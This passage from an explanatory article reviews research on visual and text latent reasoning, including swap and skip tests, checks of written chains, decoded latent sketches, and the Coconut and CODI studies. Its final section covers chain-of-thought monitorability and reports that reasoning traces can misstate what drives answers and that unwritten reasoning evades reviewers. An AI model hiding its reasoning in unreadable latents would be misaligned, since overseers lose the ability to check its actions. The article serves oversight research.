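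Skipping the latents shows roughly where they matter. On a subset of the test questions, it lowered ReaLVR's score by 4.4 points on MME-RealWorld-Lite, 4.0 on BLINK and 3.0 on HR-Bench 8K, but by only 0.7 on MMVP. As with MVH after reinforcement learning, most of the large gain on MMVP must therefore come from changes to the model's weights rather than from the latents it produces when it answers.

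The swap and the skip measure different things. Wrong latents can mislead a model badly even when correct ones add little because the photo already supplies the same information. Both seem to be true of ReaLVR. Similarly, changing AnchorSim's latents alters about a third of its answers but lowers accuracy by at most nine points.

The developers also tested how well models revise an answer when the photo changes. They asked a question about the original photo, then showed the edited photo in the same conversation and repeated the question. ReaLVR got both answers right for 68 to 73 percent of pairs, depending on the type of edit, compared with 5 to 7 percent for LVR and 49 to 54 percent for a version trained the same way but without latents. LVR probably scored so low because it tends to repeat its earlier answer, as it got 77 to 79 percent of the original photos right but only 8 to 11 percent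 of the edited ones.

Benchmark scores improved much less than the model's response to such edits. In an ablation, a model trained with a simpler visual loss, which used equal weights and no comparison with irrelevant regions, got 22.4 percent of pairs right and had an average accuracy of 61.5 percent. With the full loss, the model got 59.2 percent of pairs right and had an average accuracy of 63.6 percent. Most benchmark items ask one question about one photo, so a model can do well on them without being able to respond to such edits.

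## Can a reader of the trace see what drove the answer?

A person who wants to know why a model gave its answer usually has only the trace to go on. In the tests on helper images, some models gave the same answer when the crop was wrong, so even a visible crop can mislead the reader. A written step may misdescribe the picture, and a person can't read a latent without a tool.

### Checking each sentence against the picture

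A written chain of reasoning about a photo mixes claims about the scene ("the boat is red") with inferences ("so the answer is B"), and only the claims can be checked against the photo. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) checks them one at a time, using a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, as the judge. The judge first describes the picture, then labels each sentence of the chain as perception or reasoning, and marks each perception sentence as faithful or unfaithful to the picture.

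- unfaithful perception rate = unfaithful sentences ÷ perception sentences

If four sentences describe the harbour and one puts the boat on the wrong side of the pier, the rate is 25 percent.

Two members of the team labelled chains for 300 questions by hand. The judge agreed closely with them on how many sentences describe the picture (a correlation of 0.93), but less well on how many of those are wrong (0.69). On science questions, the correlation for wrong descriptions was 0.56, below the 0.6 that the team treats as acceptable, so the rates are rough.

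ThinkLite-VL, a version of Qwen2.5-VL 7B trained to reason at length, was wrong in 8.4 percent of its statements about the pictures in MMVP, 13.4 percent in a set of general perception questions and 22.0 percent in HallusionBench. The rate of these unfaithful statements is a poor guide to accuracy. Of the four models tested on MMVP, MM-Eureka had the lowest rate (6.9 percent) but also the fewest correct answers (30.7 percent), while OpenVLThinker had the highest rate (11.8 percent) and the most correct answers (50.7 percent).

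Uppaal and colleagues also tried to repair the chains. A detector model flags the first unfaithful sentence, and ThinkLite-VL rewrites it, up to three times, before continuing. These are the results on MMVP:

| Detector | Unfaithful sentences (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 35.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 2.1 | 32.0 |
| ThinkLite-VL itself | 6.5 | 33.3 |

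The two strong detectors removed nearly the same share of false sentences, but the run with one gained 14 correct answers out of 300 and the run with the other lost nine. If the descriptions drove the answers, we would expect both detectors to help.

The judge also can't tell whether a sentence reports something the model did. V2T, the text-only model that writes about "zoomed-in" views it never had, would pass this check whenever it got the colour of the traffic light right. Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge the broader problem that a model can go straight from its internal representation to an answer and write the chain as a justification. Their rate measures whether the text is true of the picture. Showing whether the answer depends on the text requires intervening on the text.

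### Drawing what the latents hold

*Latent Sketchpad* (2025) includes a tool for viewing latents. It adds a small network, the vision head, to Gemma3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B. The vision head produces as many feature vectors as the model's own image encoder would for a real picture, whereas Mirage compresses a helper image into four averages. At each step, the head uses the model's latest hidden state and the features of all earlier images and the unfinished one to produce the next feature vector, which becomes the model's next input. In the experiments, software starts a run of latents after each batch of maze moves, so the model doesn't choose when to draw.

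The head learns to reproduce the encoder's features for the correct helper image while the rest of the model stays fixed. A separate network, the sketch decoder, was trained on 50 million doodles from the Quick, Draw! collection to turn the features into a picture. In Gemma3 and Qwen2.5-VL, the pictures are only for human readers. The model never receives them, so its answer would be the same without the decoder.

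On 500 test mazes, Gemma3 solved 72.2 percent with latents and 70.0 percent with text alone, a difference of 11 mazes. Qwen2.5-VL solved 53.0 and 52.6 percent, a difference of two. GPT-4o, which did receive the drawn sketches, rose from 8.6 to 12.4 percent. But it got a sketch only when all its moves so far were correct, and checking that requires the answer key, which a model wouldn't have in normal use.

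The sketches are good evidence that the latents encode the maze. About 99 percent of them kept the walls, start and goal in the right places. The decoder was trained on doodles and receives only the latents, so the walls of a particular maze must have come from the latents. This shows much more than Mirage's map of vectors did.

Whether the model uses this content is less clear. Qwen2.5-VL's sketches showed a valid route in 66.6 percent of mazes, but its written moves were right in only 53.0 percent. If both figures cover the same 500 mazes, at least 68 had a valid sketch but a wrong answer, which would have misled a reader who trusted the sketch. The model draws the path after writing each batch of moves, so the last sketch can't have influenced any move. Earlier sketches could have influenced later moves, since a maze takes two or three batches on average.

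A decoder can also leave out information that the latents contain. In the earlier example, the latents for a red and a green boat differed only in their small second entry. A decoder that responded only to the first entry would draw the same boat for both, even if the second entry decided the answer.

A researcher could test both doubts. They could stop the model after its first batch of moves and swap in latents for the same maze with the path ending at a different junction. If the next moves start from the new junction, the model uses its latents to track its position, but if they continue from the old one, the sketch only illustrates the text. The researcher could then change the latents without changing the sketch. If the moves change, the latents hold information that the sketch leaves out. *Latent Sketchpad* reports neither test. ReaLVR's swaps between original and edited photos resemble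 the first, but ReaLVR has no decoder to check.

### Latents that replace written steps

Latents in text-only models are easier to study, because researchers can compare them with written steps. Most of this work uses two training methods, Coconut and CODI. Coconut replaces the written steps of a solution with latents, one step at a time, much as IVT-LR did for images. CODI trains a model with latents to match the hidden states of one that writes out its reasoning.

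*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the most favourable reading of latents. In models of up to 8 billion parameters, a linear map could predict the hidden state at the end of a written step from the matching latents, and the paper calls the latents faithful, compressed encodings of the reasoning. The interventions support this claim less well. Removing every latent changed only 10.7 percent of answers and lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.15, a drop that would take a probability of 0.70 to about 0.60. Transplanting another problem's latents changed 2.5 percent of answers, whereas transplanting a written chain changed 95.0 percent.

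Researchers changed up to 24.1 percent of answers by nudging one early latent in the direction that makes the correct answer likelier. This shows that the latents can influence the model's answers. But they computed that direction from the correct answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about what the latents do without such edits.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, first tested whether the latents were needed. They trained GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B to use six latents, then stopped the reasoning early and forced an answer. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latents. On maths word problems, the models needed at least some of the latents.

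Another of their experiments weakens the maths result. Coconut's version of GPT-2 solved 33.1 percent of the problems, against 16.8 percent for a version trained only to answer directly. The researchers then trained single models to answer either with latents or directly, using the same training data for both modes. Latents no longer had a clear advantage on maths in three of the four models, but they led by 5.9 points in the fourth, a CODI version of GPT-2. Some of the apparent need for latents may therefore come from interrupting a format the model had learned, as with the banned markers in visual models.

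Dilgren and Wiegreffe scored every word in the vocabulary against each latent and kept the top ten. One problem asks how long Carmen spent on three crosswords of 10 minutes and eight sudokus of 5 minutes. The top words at successive latents included 30, then 40, then 70, which are the two subtotals and the answer. Across the four models, they recovered a complete correct solution for 65 to 93 percent of the problems answered correctly and 24 to 36 percent of those answered wrongly. Solutions taken from other problems turned up at most 8 percent of the time, so the matches aren't just a result of keeping ten words. The latents mostly hold intermediate results, and these rates count a solution as complete even when some of its numbers come from the question instead. Without that allowance, the rates for three of the models fell to between 8 and 17 percent.

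They also changed a number in the question and checked whether the decoded subtotal changed to match. For Coconut's GPT-2, 67 percent of correct answers had a solution in which every step passed all three such checks. This is stronger evidence than finding the right numbers once, but it still tests what the latents encode, and the researchers don't claim that the model uses the solutions they recover. They add that the latents may be readable only because the models learned from written solutions.

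Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, reached a more negative view. They trained four larger models with Coconut, then swapped latents between questions on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They did the same with written chains:

| Model | Written chain: accuracy before and after swap (%) | Answers changed (%) | Latents: accuracy before and after swap (%) | Answers changed (%) |
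|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 → 43.4 | 52.8 | 60.9 → 61.0 | 17.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 → 25.3 | 73.1 | 39.7 → 40.6 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 → 37.3 | 62.3 | 71.3 → 69.9 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 → 23.7 | 74.9 | 74.4 → 71.0 | 23.1 |

Zhang and colleagues call the latents placeholders. The experiment's design partly produces the contrast with text, as it did in the comparison of wrong text with wrong crops. The models had also been trained in latent reasoning on logic puzzles, not on MMLU, so their latents may have been of little use there.

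Zhang and colleagues also report that Coconut encourages shortcuts. They trained a model on questions that came with a passage hinting at the answer. It then scored nearly 100 percent when the passage hinted at the right answer, 13 percent with no passage, and close to zero when the passage hinted at a wrong one. A model trained without such passages scored slightly above 60 percent in all three cases. The researchers blame the latents, because errors caused by the hints jumped after the first round of training, when latents were introduced. But by then the model had also trained longer on the data with hints. Training on the same data with written reasoning throughout would show how much the latents added. Even so, a reader would want a trace to reveal this kind of failure, and a run of latents has no text in which to notice it.

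Task difficulty may explain some of the disagreement. A small model can't do several steps of arithmetic at once, so storing subtotals helps it, whereas an 8-billion-parameter model either can recall a fact or can't. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) also tests the scratchpad idea, in a chess model, and favors "Weights Over the Scratchpad" in its subtitle.

### What reviewers can rely on

These questions matter for oversight because developers now commonly use one AI model to review another's actions and written reasoning. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), defines a system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what it is doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that reasoning in human language gives overseers a rare, though imperfect and possibly fragile, chance to spot an intention to misbehave.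 People outside the developer may see less of this reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives users summaries of its models' reasoning, not the raw text.

Written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from AISI, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that, without writing out its working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems estimated to take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was problems estimated to take the student about six minutes.

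These findings concern written reasoning, not visual latents. The studies of Coconut and CODI did not use images, and *Journey Before Destination* covers only the sentences about images. *Latent Sketchpad* covers visual latents but doesn't test whether a reviewer could catch anything from the sketches.

For now, little of what drives an answer is probably hidden in visual latents. They appear mostly in research models of around 7 billion parameters, many of which answer just as well without them. That could change if methods such as AnchorSim and ReaLVR succeed, because they aim to make the answer depend on vectors that no one can read directly. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) describes the same trade-off for text, where skipping words saves computation but leaves no readable trace. Before a reviewer could rely on sketches decoded from a model whose answers depend on visual latents, its developers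 would need to run something like the junction test.
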